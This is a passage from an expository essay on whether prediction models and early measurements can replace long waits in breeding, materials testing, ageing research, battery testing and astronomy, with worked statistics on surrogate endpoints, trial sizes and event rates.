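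In breeding, better prediction raises *r*, the accuracy of selection. If the breeding cycle stayed the same length, raising the accuracy of genomic selection from 0.4 to 0.6 would make progress 50% faster. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, even a perfect model would make progress only 2.5 times as fast as it is at 0.4. A model that stayed accurate for longer would also let breeders make more crosses before running new field trials to retrain it. Models can also use cheaper measurements. Cobb and colleagues cite work in wheat in which measurements from the air, combined with family or DNA records, predicted grain yield nearly as well as weighing the harvest did. That lets breeders harvest only some of the plots, though they still have to wait for the plants to grow.

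Replacing the years of a variety trial is harder. *The accuracy of prediction of genomic selection in elite hybrid rye populations* found that predictions were consistently less accurate for plants in a season the model hadn't been trained on than in one it had, and the same was true of sites. The study covered only two years and four sites, so the model had little chance to learn how weather affects how varieties rank. A newer model trained on decades of official trials, with daily weather and soil records, might learn that early-flowering varieties escape summer heat, and estimate how a new variety would have done in past summers.

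The German records would allow a fair test. Researchers could train a model on all trials up to 2010, give it each later variety's DNA data and first-year results, and see whether it ranks the varieties as well as three years of trials did. They would have to include rejected varieties as well as the approved ones that Laidig and colleagues analysed, because a model trained only on approved varieties would have little basis for identifying those that fail.

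Materials researchers have a similar archive. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science has published creep results for decades, including one test that ran for more than 40 years, and researchers have trained machine learning models on them. They often check these models on a random part of the data held back from training. This overstates the models' accuracy, because the held-back specimens often come from the same batches of steel as the training specimens and were tested for similar lengths of time. A model for predicting long lives should be trained only on the short tests and checked against the long ones.

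A model would save time by letting engineers extrapolate further from short creep tests. Creep specialists commonly refuse to extrapolate beyond three times the length of their longest tests, so estimating a steel's strength at 100,000 hours takes tests of about 33,000 hours, or 3.8 years. A model that engineers could trust to ten times the test length would cut that to 1.1 years. To justify that trust, it would have to predict the drop in Grade 92's strength from short tests alone, without having learned from long tests of any similar steel. Microscope images might help, because particles in the steel begin to coarsen long before it breaks. Battery researchers similarly try to predict a cell's life from small early changes.

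A laboratory with enough machines could run creep tests on a hundred AI-designed alloys at once. But if finding the best alloy takes several rounds of adjustment, and each round takes 3.8 years, three rounds take more than 11 years. Cutting each round to 1.1 years would reduce the total for three rounds to 3.3 years, less than a single round takes now.

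## Can an early measurement replace a late one? Ageing and batteries

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that researchers use in place of the late outcome they care about. Doctors use blood pressure this way. A drug can lower it within weeks, but showing that the drug prevents strokes takes years. Battery engineers have learned to predict a cell's lifespan from a few days of use. Ageing researchers want a similar early measurement for human lifespan, and Amodei's hopes for medicine depend partly on their finding one.

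### Lifespan studies in five species

The simplest way to shorten a lifespan study is to use an animal that dies sooner.

| Species | Typical lifespan | Studies that fit end to end in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2 to 3 weeks | about 100 |
| African turquoise killifish | 4 to 8 months | about 9 |
| Mouse | 2 to 3 years | 2 or 3 |
| Rhesus monkey | about 26 years | none |
| Human | about 80 years | none |

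The killifish lives in pools that dry up, and it ages faster than almost any other laboratory vertebrate. According to *The African turquoise killifish*, a doctoral student can run several rounds of lifespan experiments during their training, using the results of each round to design the next.

A short-lived species is a kind of surrogate, because researchers hope that what works in it will work in people. Some effects do carry over between species. Rapamycin, for example, lengthens life in yeast, worms, flies and mice, as *Bench to bedside* reports. The size of the effect is harder to carry over. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* describes two worm experiments in which rapamycin lengthened life by 29% and by only 9%.

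### Rapamycin in elderly mice

The Interventions Testing Program breeds its mice from four inbred strains, so the mice are all full siblings but each is genetically unique. This makes a drug that only corrects a weakness of one strain less likely to look like a treatment for ageing. The program uses enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in average lifespan, even if one of its three laboratories produces no data.

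Its best-known result concerns rapamycin, a drug used to suppress the immune system in transplant patients. Rapamycin broke down in mouse food, and developing a protective coating took so long that the mice were 600 days old before they received the drug. Harrison, Strong and colleagues (2009), in *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice*, estimate that this is equivalent to about 60 years in a person. Rapamycin still increased the age at which 90% of the mice had died, by 14% in females and 9% in males. It increased life expectancy from the start of treatment by 38% in females and 28% in males.

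The same paper shows how much time an early analysis can save. In the group that started rapamycin at nine months, the treated mice already had a clearly lower risk of death when about half of the females and two-thirds of the males had died. The oldest mice in that group were then 995 days old, so this result came many months before the last deaths. It was still too early to tell whether the drug lengthened the longest lives, because that depends on the mice that die last.

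### Two monkey studies, two answers

In the late 1980s two American groups began feeding rhesus monkeys about 30% less than usual. This treatment, called caloric restriction, lengthens life in most strains of laboratory mice and rats. The University of Wisconsin started with 76 adult monkeys, and the National Institute on Aging (NIA) used 121, aged from 1 to 23. *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017) compared the results up to July 2015. In Wisconsin, monkeys on the normal diet died at almost twice the rate of the restricted ones. At the NIA, restriction had no clear effect on survival.

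The studies differed in many ways. The Wisconsin control monkeys could eat as much as they liked during the day, and sugar made up 45% of their carbohydrate. The NIA controls got measured rations with less than 7% sugar and were lighter, so they may already have been getting some of the benefit of restriction. Endometriosis, a disease of the womb lining, also killed 12 of the 44 NIA females that started the diet young or as adults, compared with 2 of 30 in Wisconsin.

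Testing any of these explanations properly would take new monkeys and another quarter of a century. The groups could have avoided this second experiment by feeding several kinds of control diet side by side in 1987, but they would have needed many more monkeys.

Both studies were also small. If restriction almost halves the death rate, as the Wisconsin figures suggest, a study needs about 81 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The Wisconsin study had only 76 monkeys, so it could have missed the effect even after all of them had died.

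### Counting deaths in people

That figure of 81 comes from the standard formula for trials with two equal groups, which also gave the earlier fracture counts for osteoporosis drugs:

*D* = 4(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (ln HR)²

*D* is the number of deaths the researchers must observe. HR, the hazard ratio, is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. *z*₁ is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and *z*₂ is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. *D* is about 630 for a drug that cuts the death rate by 20% (HR = 0.8), and about 2,830 for one that cuts it by 10% (HR = 0.9).

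The number of participants doesn't appear in the formula. As with fractures, enrolling more people only means that the trial reaches the required number of deaths sooner. Suppose 2% of the untreated people die each year. A trial of 3,000 people would need about 13 years to reach 630 deaths if that rate stayed constant, or about nine if it doubled every eight years, as death rates roughly do in later life. A trial of 30,000 people would need about 14 months.

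The larger trial is fast only if the drug acts quickly. If the drug took two years to start working, a 30,000-person trial would need a little over three years, even if the statisticians knew about the delay and counted only the later deaths. If they counted every death, the trial would need about 4.4 years, because the early deaths would dilute the effect. Such a delay is plausible, since two of the drugs that lengthened life in the 2021 mouse study changed survival only after midlife.

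Researchers can also count events that are more common than death. The TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin) would have given 3,000 older people either metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, or a placebo for about five years. It would have measured how long they went without a new case of heart disease, cancer, dementia or another major illness. If 5% of the placebo group had a new case each year and metformin prevented a fifth of such cases, the trial would reach 630 cases in just over five years.

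Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who leads the trial, first proposed it about ten years ago, but it has not begun. According to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, he had persuaded the FDA to accept the design by 2019 and had raised much of the money, but was still looking for the rest. Leslie (2026), in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*, reported in March that the trial never started because of a lack of funds. Zhavoronkov and colleagues explain that companies didn't step in because metformin is a generic drug, so nobody could earn back the cost of a long trial. The institutional delay has lasted about twice as long as the trial would have taken.

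### How an ageing clock works

Many researchers hope to measure ageing in a blood sample instead of counting deaths. The most common method uses DNA methylation, in which cells attach a small chemical tag, a methyl group, to particular places on their DNA. Researchers measure the fraction of cells in the sample that carry the tag at each place. Many of these fractions gradually rise or fall as people get older.

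To build a clock, researchers measure hundreds of thousands of places in people whose ages they know. A statistical procedure then picks the few hundred most informative ones and gives each a weight. To estimate a new person's age, researchers multiply that person's fractions by the weights and add up the results.

The first clocks were trained to predict calendar age. A perfect clock of this kind would give the same reading to every 60-year-old, healthy or dying, so only its errors could reveal anything about health. Later clocks were therefore trained on other measures. GrimAge was trained on how long people in a long-running study went on to live. DunedinPACE was based on about 1,000 New Zealanders born in 1972 and 1973. Researchers examined their hearts, lungs, kidneys, teeth and other organs four times between the ages of 26 and 45, worked out how fast each person had declined, and then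 looked for a methylation pattern that matched. A DunedinPACE reading of 1 means one year of ageing per calendar year. The test needs only one blood sample, but developing it required 20 years of observation.

### Two years of eating less

The CALERIE trial assigned 220 healthy adults who weren't obese either to cut their calories by 25% for two years or to eat as usual. The restricted group cut theirs by about 12% on average. *The CALERIE™ Genomic Data Resource* reports that the trial produced no lasting change in its two main measurements, resting metabolic rate and body temperature, although the dieters' cardiometabolic health improved broadly.

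Waziry (2022), in *Does Caloric Restriction Slow the Process of Biological Aging?*, compared six methylation measures in the 197 participants with DNA data. The diet slowed DunedinPACE at both one and two years. GrimAge and an older version of DunedinPACE moved in the same direction, and the other three clocks moved slightly in the opposite direction, but chance could explain all five of these changes.

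One reason for the disagreement is that the clocks measure different things. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, compare an ordinary clock to a car's odometer, which records the distance travelled, and contrast it with a speedometer. DunedinPACE is closer to a speedometer because it estimates the pace of ageing, and Belsky (2023), in *Effect of Long-Term Caloric Restriction on the Pace of Biological Aging*, reports that it slowed by about 3%. Over two years, a 3% slowing would leave a person about three weeks biologically younger than they would otherwise have been. If changes in a clock's reading typically vary by two years from person to person, a trial would need about 17,000 people per group to detect that difference. CALERIE could therefore have slowed ageing without a detectable change in the ordinary clocks.

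The diet could also have changed the reading on the pace-of-ageing clock without slowing ageing. *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans, CALERIETM Trial Analysis* examined the same participants' DNA at groups of sites that earlier research had linked to age, body weight and smoking. The diet shifted the weight-linked and smoking-linked sites in the healthy direction, but the age-linked sites towards older readings. Losing weight changes the blood in many ways, and a clock trained on organ health might pick up some of those changes.

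In other groups of people, a 3% lower DunedinPACE reading is associated with about a 15% lower risk of death. Testing whether this holds for people who lower their reading by dieting would require about 1,190 deaths. CALERIE's participants were mostly young and middle-aged. At a death rate of 0.2% a year, a group of 220 such people would take about 2,700 years to reach that number, even if everyone who died were replaced. A trial of 30,000 older people could do it in a little over two years, if the benefit came at once and they could all keep to the diet.

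### Surrogates that misled

Lowering someone's clock reading may not lengthen their life, even if people with low readings live longer. The statistician Ross Prentice set out the standard test for a surrogate in 1989. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if testing whether the treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the real outcome. The treatment has to affect both, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome. The hardest condition to meet is that the drug's whole effect must pass through the surrogate, so that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, knowing whether the patient took the drug adds nothing to the prediction.

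That condition failed in a well-known case from heart medicine. After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) gave about 1,500 patients either one of the drugs or a placebo. Every patient had already taken a drug that suppressed their extra beats. After ten months on average, 63 people on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also caused other, more dangerous rhythms.

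Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, improved two surrogates. In a trial of about 15,000 people, it raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25% within a year. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because 93 people taking the drug had died, against 59 in the comparison group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and disturbed the body's salt-regulating hormones, which may explain some of the deaths.

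LDL had already been tested far more strictly than any ageing clock has. Large statin trials had found that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks and saves lives. But those trials couldn't show what a chemically unrelated drug would do through other mechanisms. An AI model that perfectly predicted torcetrapib's effect on cholesterol would have led to the same mistake Pfizer made, unless it also predicted the drug's effects on the rest of the body.

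### What it takes to trust a surrogate

To validate a surrogate, researchers need trials that measured both the early marker and the late outcome, so somebody has to wait for the outcome at least once. One trial can't show a pattern, so statisticians usually plot many trials as points on a graph, with the drug's effect on the marker along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. If the points fall close to a line, the marker is a fair guide to a new drug of the same general sort. The researchers who spent 12 years persuading regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials used this method on dozens of finished trials of several kinds of drug.

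Old trials can supply these points without a new wait if researchers kept blood samples. Semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, cut deaths by 19% over about three years in a trial of some 17,600 people with heart disease. Researchers with samples from such a trial could check whether a clock's readings changed in the first year and whether that change accounted for the later difference in deaths. One trial in people with heart disease wouldn't settle how to interpret the clock in healthy people.

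A more basic problem in human ageing is that no drug is known to slow it, as Austad and colleagues note. Without a drug that works, researchers can't show that an early marker detects success, though a failed drug can reveal a marker that wrongly indicates benefit. The first successful trial will therefore have to run until the late outcome can be measured.

Regulators do not yet have an ageing marker they can accept. The FDA recognises some surrogates as established and lets companies use others provisionally if they are reasonably likely to predict a benefit, though companies must usually confirm that benefit later. It approves treatments for particular diseases, and according to Leslie, researchers have had to aim trials at an age-related disease rather than at ageing itself.

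The US government is paying to change this. Leslie reports that ARPA-H, a federal agency for ambitious medical research, awarded up to $144 million to seven teams in February 2026 to prepare for large trials. Andrew Brack, who manages the programme, wants trials "that don't last 20 years". One team is combining health records and wrist-monitor data into a score meant to predict death, disease and hospital stays over the next two decades. John Newman of the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, a member of that team, calls the goal "the blood pressure of aging". Barzilai's group is searching samples from earlier trials of four drugs, including metformin and rapamycin, for markers that changed. A team in San Antonio will give rapamycin, semaglutide or another diabetes drug to healthy people in their sixties and measure physical and mental decline. Patients notice decline, so a drug that slows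 it would be worth having even if it didn't lengthen life.

### A one-year test for mouse ageing

Researchers have a better chance of validating a marker in mice, because they already know some treatments that slow ageing in mice. Austad and colleagues describe 12 measurements that differ between ordinary mice and at least ten kinds of slow-ageing mice, whether a drug, a diet or a mutation slowed their ageing. The 12 include measurements of a heat-producing protein in fat and of two proteins that support brain cells. These "aging rate indicators" are meant to show how fast an animal is ageing from one measurement at one age.

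A full lifespan study takes three to four years from birth and costs $100,000 to $300,000. Most of the indicator studies treated mice from 4 months of age and examined them at 12 months, with 10 to 20 of each sex per group. Austad and colleagues estimate that such a test could be about four times faster and cost a twentieth as much, if it proves able to tell good drugs from bad ones.

An indicator test would save the most time for a drug that needs several rounds of improvement. Four lifespan studies in a row, each starting with 4-month-old mice, take about 12 years. If an eight-month indicator test replaced each of the first three, the sequence would take about five years and still end with a lifespan study.

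The indicators could mislead. Rapamycin, the most reliable life-extending drug, does not raise the heat-producing protein in white fat, and exercise might raise the brain proteins without slowing ageing. Nearly all of the data come from one research group and one stock of mice. Most measurements require killing the animal, so nobody can check whether an individual mouse with good readings lives longer. The researchers are looking for indicators they can measure in blood, and *Discrimination of normal from slow-aging mice by plasma metabolomic and proteomic features* compares blood from seven kinds of slow-ageing mice with blood from ordinary ones.

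Testing an indicator on drugs that failed matters as much as testing it on drugs that worked. Fewer than 20% of the drugs that experts suggest to the testing program lengthen life. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate drugs work, and an indicator catches 80% of them but also passes 20% of the failures. It would be a helpful filter, but only 16 of the 32 drugs it passed would work. The program has stored tissue from treated 22-month-old mice since its 2015 cohort, so researchers could measure an indicator's false alarms on drugs whose lifespan results they already have.

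The same shortage of examples limits AI systems. Austad and colleagues point out that an image classifier learns to tell dogs from cats by training on many pictures of each, whereas very few drugs are proven to lengthen the lives of mice. AI developers have had to train on weaker substitutes, such as results in worms or readings from ageing clocks, and any flaws in these carry over into the predictions.

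Fish that die within a year allow a more direct check. In *Lifelong behavioral screen reveals an architecture of vertebrate aging*, Bedbrook, Nath and colleagues (2026) filmed 81 killifish continuously from puberty to death and trained a model on how they moved and slept. From about 70 days of age, the model could use one day of behaviour to predict with over 70% accuracy whether a male would live past 200 days. Long-lived fish swam faster and slept mostly at night. Although the model was trained only on males, it correctly classified 74% of females as short-lived at 70 days.

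The researchers then put some fish on a diet that had lengthened killifish lives in earlier work, feeding them only three times a day, all in the morning. At about 105 days, these fish behaved like fish 42 days younger. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because the researchers stopped filming at 110 days and didn't see whether the dieting fish lived longer. The model also judges age partly by sleep timing, so the diet could have shifted its estimate partly by changing when the fish were awake, much as torcetrapib affected patients in ways that cholesterol didn't capture. Following the fish until they died would take less than another year.

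### Batteries that reveal their lifespan early

Battery researchers have gone further with early prediction than ageing researchers have. A lithium-ion cell loses a little capacity each time it charges and discharges. Its cycle life is usually defined as the number of cycles before its capacity falls to 80% of its rated value, and testing a good cell to that point can take months.

In 2019 Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and colleagues ran 124 cells until they wore out, using dozens of fast-charging patterns. The cells lasted between about 150 and 2,300 cycles. At cycle 100 most had barely lost any capacity, so capacity was a poor predictor of which would fail early. The researchers found a much better predictor by comparing each cell's discharge voltage curve at cycle 100 with its curve at cycle 10. Cells whose curves had changed unevenly wore out sooner, and a model using this signal predicted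 cycle life with an error of about 9%.

The following year Attia and colleagues used such a model to search for a good way to charge a cell in ten minutes. They had 224 candidate charging patterns and a machine that could test 48 cells at once. After 100 cycles, which took about four days, the model predicted each cell's life, and an algorithm chose which patterns to try next. Four rounds took 16 days, while testing every pattern to failure would have taken more than 500. If a typical cell lasts 1,000 cycles, four full-length rounds would have taken about 160 days. On that assumption, early prediction made the search about ten times faster, and the algorithm's choice of tests made it about three times faster again. When the team ran nine patterns to failure on fresh cells, the model's predictions of absolute lifetime proved inaccurate, but it had ranked the patterns well.

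Later work has shortened the early window further and tried the method on other cells. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) predicted the lifetimes of 123 cells from about their first 50 cycles, with an error of 9.1% for single cells and 6.4% for the averages of 37 groups. Its model was trained on published data from small cylindrical cells but predicted the lifetimes of large flat cells of the kind used in cars. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (Pregowska and Marynowicz, 2026) reports that predictions across several datasets become informative within 5 to 20 cycles.

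Some of the large speed-ups in this research shorten the measurement but not the ageing. *Lie Generator Networks Extract EIS-Grade Battery Diagnostics from Pulse Relaxation Data* (2026) examines 374 cells and gets slightly better predictions from 4.7 minutes of electrical pulses than from 42 hours of capacity tests, which makes the measuring about 540 times faster. But the cells still take as long as before to wear between measurements.

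A model can also score well because its target is easy to predict. *Early Cycle Charge Trajectory Generative Prediction and Full Life Cycle Health Management* (2026) used nine early cycles of an iron-chromium flow battery, which stores energy in tanks of liquid, to predict its later charging curves with an error below 1%. This error is in voltage and current, not lifetime. If the curves change slowly, simply repeating the last observed curve might be nearly as accurate.

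How well a model works on a new chemistry is still uncertain. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) presents a single model meant to cover many kinds of cell, whose early behaviour and eventual lifetime both vary with materials, manufacturing and operating conditions. A cell that fails in a way absent from the training data could look healthy for its first 100 cycles. Battery makers can check for this by running a few cells of each new type to failure while they use the predictions for the rest.

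The predictions are also for laboratory tests, whereas a car battery spends most of its life parked. Cells lose capacity while idle as well as in use, and a few months of nonstop cycling gives a model little information about the effect of 15 years parked. Engineers can speed up idle loss by storing cells in a warm room, but estimating the loss at normal temperatures then depends on an uncertain activation energy, as in other oven tests.

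### Why ageing is harder

The main difference is that the mouse program lacks treatments with large effects. Changing the charging pattern gave some cells fifteen times the life of others, so the model could learn from extreme cases what early damage looks like. The best drug combination in mice lengthened median life by 29%, and most of the successful drugs did much less. The mouse program does have many more finished lives to work with, since it follows about 2,000 animals in each yearly cohort, compared with 124 cells in the 2019 study.

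Lifespan also varies a lot between animals for reasons unrelated to treatment. In the program's records, untreated males lived an average of 766 days, with a standard deviation of 243. A drug that adds 10% raises the average by 77 days, less than a third of the standard deviation. A model can therefore predict quite well which mice will die young and still fail to show whether a drug has helped them.

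People vary at least as much, and researchers can't give them identical food and housing from birth. Progress on human markers may therefore be quickest with treatments that have large effects on a single disease, where a few years of trial data can show whether the early measurement was right.

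## Can watching more replace watching longer? Astronomy and earthquakes

Astronomers can't make a star age faster, and seismologists wouldn't shake a fault under a town to make it rupture sooner, but they can watch more stars and more faults. This replaces waiting very well when researchers want to see a rare event and any example will do. It helps less with something that repeats, such as an orbit, because a full cycle takes the same time however many orbits astronomers watch. To learn about one particular object, such as the Sun or the fault under a city, researchers have to wait for it or find a substitute.

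### Waiting for a supernova

When a massive star runs out of fuel, its core collapses and the rest usually explodes as a core-collapse supernova. Astronomers treat these explosions as a Poisson process, meaning that one is equally likely in every year, whatever happened in earlier years. If there are λ explosions a year on average, the chance of seeing at least one in *T* years is

*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*T*)

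Rozwadowska, Vissani and Cappellaro (2020), in *On the rate of core collapse supernovae in the Milky Way*, combined several kinds of evidence, including counts of massive stars and supernovae in other galaxies, to estimate that our Galaxy has 1.63 ± 0.46 core collapses a century. At that rate, the median wait for the next one is about 43 years. The average wait is longer, about 61 years, because a few waits are very long.

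Time already spent waiting for a star in the Milky Way to explode doesn't bring the next explosion closer. By 2020, detectors had watched for neutrinos from a collapsing star there for the equivalent of 39.7 years and found none. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, including the dust that hides most of the Galaxy from telescopes. The median wait from 2020 was still 43 years.

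The rate is uncertain. *Core-collapse supernova detections from Einstein Telescope within the Milky Way* (Giudice, De Santis and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates from 0.5 to 7.2 per century, which imply average waits of about 200 years and 14 years.

| Explosions per century | Median wait | Chance of one in the next 10 years | Chance of none in 39.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 years | 5% | 82% |
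| 1.63 | 43 years | 15% | 52% |
| 7.2 | 10 years | 51% | 6% |

The quiet years therefore tell astronomers something, since they make the highest rate look unlikely.

A thousand galaxies like ours would together have about 16 core collapses a year. Astronomers can therefore learn how bright supernovae get and how quickly they fade without a long wait, by watching many distant galaxies. But light can't escape from a collapsing core, so these observations show little of what makes the star explode. Neutrinos and gravitational waves (ripples in space) do escape, but both are hard to detect from far away.

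Detectors have caught neutrinos from only one supernova, about two dozen of them in 1987. It was about 160,000 light-years away, in a small galaxy next to ours. *What can be learned from a future supernova neutrino detection?* (2017) puts the most likely distance of the next one in the Milky Way at just under 33,000 light-years. From there, today's largest detectors would catch thousands of neutrinos, enough to follow the collapse through stages that each last a fraction of a second. The number falls with the square of the distance, so the same explosion in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would produce about one detection. Watching a thousand galaxies therefore can't replace waiting for a supernova close enough to show these stages.

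Giudice and colleagues calculate that the Einstein Telescope, a planned European gravitational-wave detector, could pick up a typical core collapse from about 330,000 light-years away. That covers the whole Milky Way, but Andromeda is more than seven times as far. The telescope would provide far more information about each explosion than present detectors could, but explosions would be no more frequent. It also has to be running when the star collapses, and at the middle rate in the table, a detector that opens in ten years has a 15% chance of missing a collapse before it opens.

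### Mass and range in place of years

Some theories predict that protons, which are found in every atom, can decay. The average proton would last far longer than the universe has existed, so physicists watch an enormous number at once rather than wait for one to decay. Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of pure water under a Japanese mountain, is lined with light sensors to detect the flash a decaying proton would produce.

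Physicists measure the exposure in kiloton-years, or thousands of tonnes of water multiplied by years of watching. A proton's risk of decaying, unlike a mouse's risk of dying, doesn't rise with age, so watching 20,000 tonnes for one year is equivalent to watching 1,000 tonnes for 20 years.

Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, analysed 450 kiloton-years of data collected between 1996 and 2018 and found no sign of protons decaying into a positron and a pion, the decay that many theories favour. Each kiloton of water holds about 3.3 × 10³² protons, so the exposure was about 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years. If the expected number of decays had been 2.3, the chance of seeing none would have been about 10% (exp(−2.3) ≈ 0.1). Dividing the exposure by 2.3 therefore gives a minimum lifetime of about 6.5 × 10³⁴ years at 90% confidence. The published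 limit is lower, at 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, because the analysis can recognise only some of the decays.

The limit has grown almost in proportion to exposure. Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues reported the detector's first result in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0* in 1998, with an exposure of 25.5 kiloton-years and a limit of 1.6 × 10³³ years. By 2020, the exposure was 18 times as large and the limit 15 times as high. This can't continue indefinitely, because neutrinos made in the atmosphere sometimes produce signals that look like proton decay. Once these false alarms are common, ten times the exposure raises the limit only about threefold.

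Part of the gain came from analysing old data better. Physicists had ignored events near the tank's walls, which are harder to reconstruct. Improved methods let Takenaka and colleagues use 27.2 kilotons of the water instead of 22.5, even in recordings made years earlier. This added 78 kiloton-years, as much as three and a half years of running the detector. They also used a neural network to spot neutrons, which often accompany the false alarms. These and other improvements halved the expected background compared with the previous analysis.

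A larger tank would save more time. According to the *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026), Hyper-Kamiokande will have 188 kilotons of usable water and should start in 2027. It could match Super-Kamiokande's 450 kiloton-years in about two years and five months. With the same methods, it would reach a limit of 10³⁵ years in about ten years, compared with nearly 70 for Super-Kamiokande. However, building it will have taken about seven years.

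Gravitational-wave astronomers can increase their exposure by extending a detector's range. Most of the waves they detect come from merging pairs of black holes or neutron stars. A detector with twice the range covers eight times the volume of space, so it can detect about eight times as many mergers a year. The American LIGO detectors found no gravitational waves between 2002 and 2010. After an upgrade that at least tripled their range, they detected their first merger in September 2015, within days of starting to observe again. Running the old detectors for another few years would probably have achieved much less.

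### Orbits and slow waves

Astronomers find many planets by watching for transits, small dips in a star's light as a planet crosses in front of it. A planet like Earth orbiting a star like the Sun would dim the star by less than 0.01% for about 13 hours once a year. The first dip shows that something may be there, the second suggests how long the orbit takes, and the third tests whether the dips are regular. Seeing all three takes between two and three years, depending on where the planet is in its orbit when observations start.

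Only about one such planet in 200 has an orbit that lines up with our view, so astronomers have to watch a lot of stars. NASA's Kepler telescope watched about 150,000 of them for four years. A telescope that watched ten times as many for only one year would see many Earth-like planets dim their stars once, but it couldn't measure any of their orbits from repeated transits. Astronomers can shorten the wait by looking for planets around red dwarfs, which are so dim that a planet with Earth's temperature has to orbit very close in, often in days or weeks. But such a planet may have a very different history from Earth's.

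A planet like Jupiter takes nearly 12 years to orbit a star like the Sun. It pulls the star back and forth at about 12.5 metres a second, which astronomers can detect in the star's light. After three or four years they would see the star's speed changing, but a heavier planet on a longer orbit could cause a similar change. More precise measurements help to tell the two apart sooner, though a second planet can make this harder.

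Sometimes a known law of nature makes it unnecessary to observe a full cycle. In 1801 the Italian astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi followed the newly discovered asteroid Ceres for 41 days before losing it in the Sun's glare. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out its orbit, and astronomers found Ceres close to where he predicted at the end of the year. Piazzi had seen only about 2% of its 4.6-year orbit, but that was enough because the law of gravity was known, he could see the asteroid directly, and almost nothing but the Sun was pulling on it.

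Pulsar astronomers are less fortunate. Pulsars are spinning remnants of dead stars that emit very regular radio pulses, and a gravitational wave passing Earth makes the pulses arrive slightly early or late. In June 2023, the North American group NANOGrav reported evidence of very slow waves, probably from pairs of giant black holes, in up to 15 years of pulses from 67 pulsars. A wave that completes one cycle in 15 years has a frequency of about 2 nanohertz, or two billionths of a cycle per second. Over 15 years, a slower wave looks much like a steady drift. Each pulsar's spin also slows at its own rate. Astronomers have to estimate that slowing from the same pulses and subtract it, which removes most of the slow wave too.

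Timing more pulsars strengthens the evidence for gravitational waves but doesn't help much with detecting lower-frequency ones, and reaching 1 nanohertz takes about 32 years of data. Older data can lengthen the record but are less precise. The European Pulsar Timing Array had 24.7 years of data and found stronger evidence for the waves in the most recent 10.3 years, which came from modern equipment, than in the full set.

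### The Rubin Observatory's ten years

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile combines watching more with watching longer. According to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026), its ten-year survey officially began at the end of June 2026, after more than 20 years of preparation. The telescope will photograph the whole southern sky every few nights. Laser Focus World's *NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory begins capturing a ‘movie’ of the cosmos* reports that it will photograph each point about 800 times and send out as many as seven million alerts a night about changes in the sky.

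Some of Rubin's results don't need ten years of observing. It found more than 11,000 new asteroids in a month and a half of early test observations, because an asteroid survey depends mainly on how much sky the telescope covers. Observations of rare explosions will also start to accumulate in the first year. But if a star brightens every eight years, Rubin will have seen only one full cycle and part of another by 2036. Nobody could read seven million alerts a night, so astronomers already depend on software to choose which ones other telescopes should follow up. Better AI could make those choices faster and help telescopes catch short-lived events before they fade, but it can't supply the observations Rubin will make in 2036.

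### One Sun and one overdue star

The number of dark spots on the Sun rises and falls about every 11 years, though individual cycles have lasted from about nine to 14 years. One of the best predictors of the next cycle's strength is the magnetic field near the Sun's poles when the spots are fewest. Astronomers have measured that field regularly only since 1976, which covers five of these quiet periods, so even a perfect analysis would be based on only five examples.

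Observing other stars helps a little. In the 1960s, astronomers at Mount Wilson in California began monitoring about a hundred Sun-like stars. Some had cycles of different lengths, and others had none. This shows how stars like the Sun can behave, but not what the Sun will do next. Tree rings are a better record of the Sun itself. Solar activity affects how much radioactive carbon forms in the air, and researchers have used this to trace the 11-year cycle over about a thousand years. The rings show how strong past cycles were, but not the magnetic field at the Sun's poles.

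T Coronae Borealis, nicknamed the Blaze Star, shows how hard it is to time an event from very few examples. It is a pair of stars about 3,000 light-years away. A white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, pulls gas from a red giant until the gas explodes and the pair becomes visible to the naked eye. Astronomers recorded eruptions in 1866 and 1946, so they expected the next about 80 years after the last. When the pair dimmed in 2023 and 2024, as it had before the 1946 eruption, some expected it to erupt as early as 2024. EarthSky's *When will the Blaze Star erupt?* (2026) reported on 3 November 2026 that it still hadn't erupted.

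A paper published in October 2024 gave 25 June 2026 as the most likely date for the eruption. That day, Republic World's *The ‘Blaze Star’ Could Light Up Tonight's Sky* (2026) noted that several earlier predictions had failed. MeteoWeb's *Fiammata cosmica* (2026) gives the next favourable date as 8 February 2027. The two dates are 228 days apart, about the time the two stars take to orbit each other, so the method can keep producing a new date after each failure. With only one well-measured gap between eruptions, nobody can say how regular the star is.

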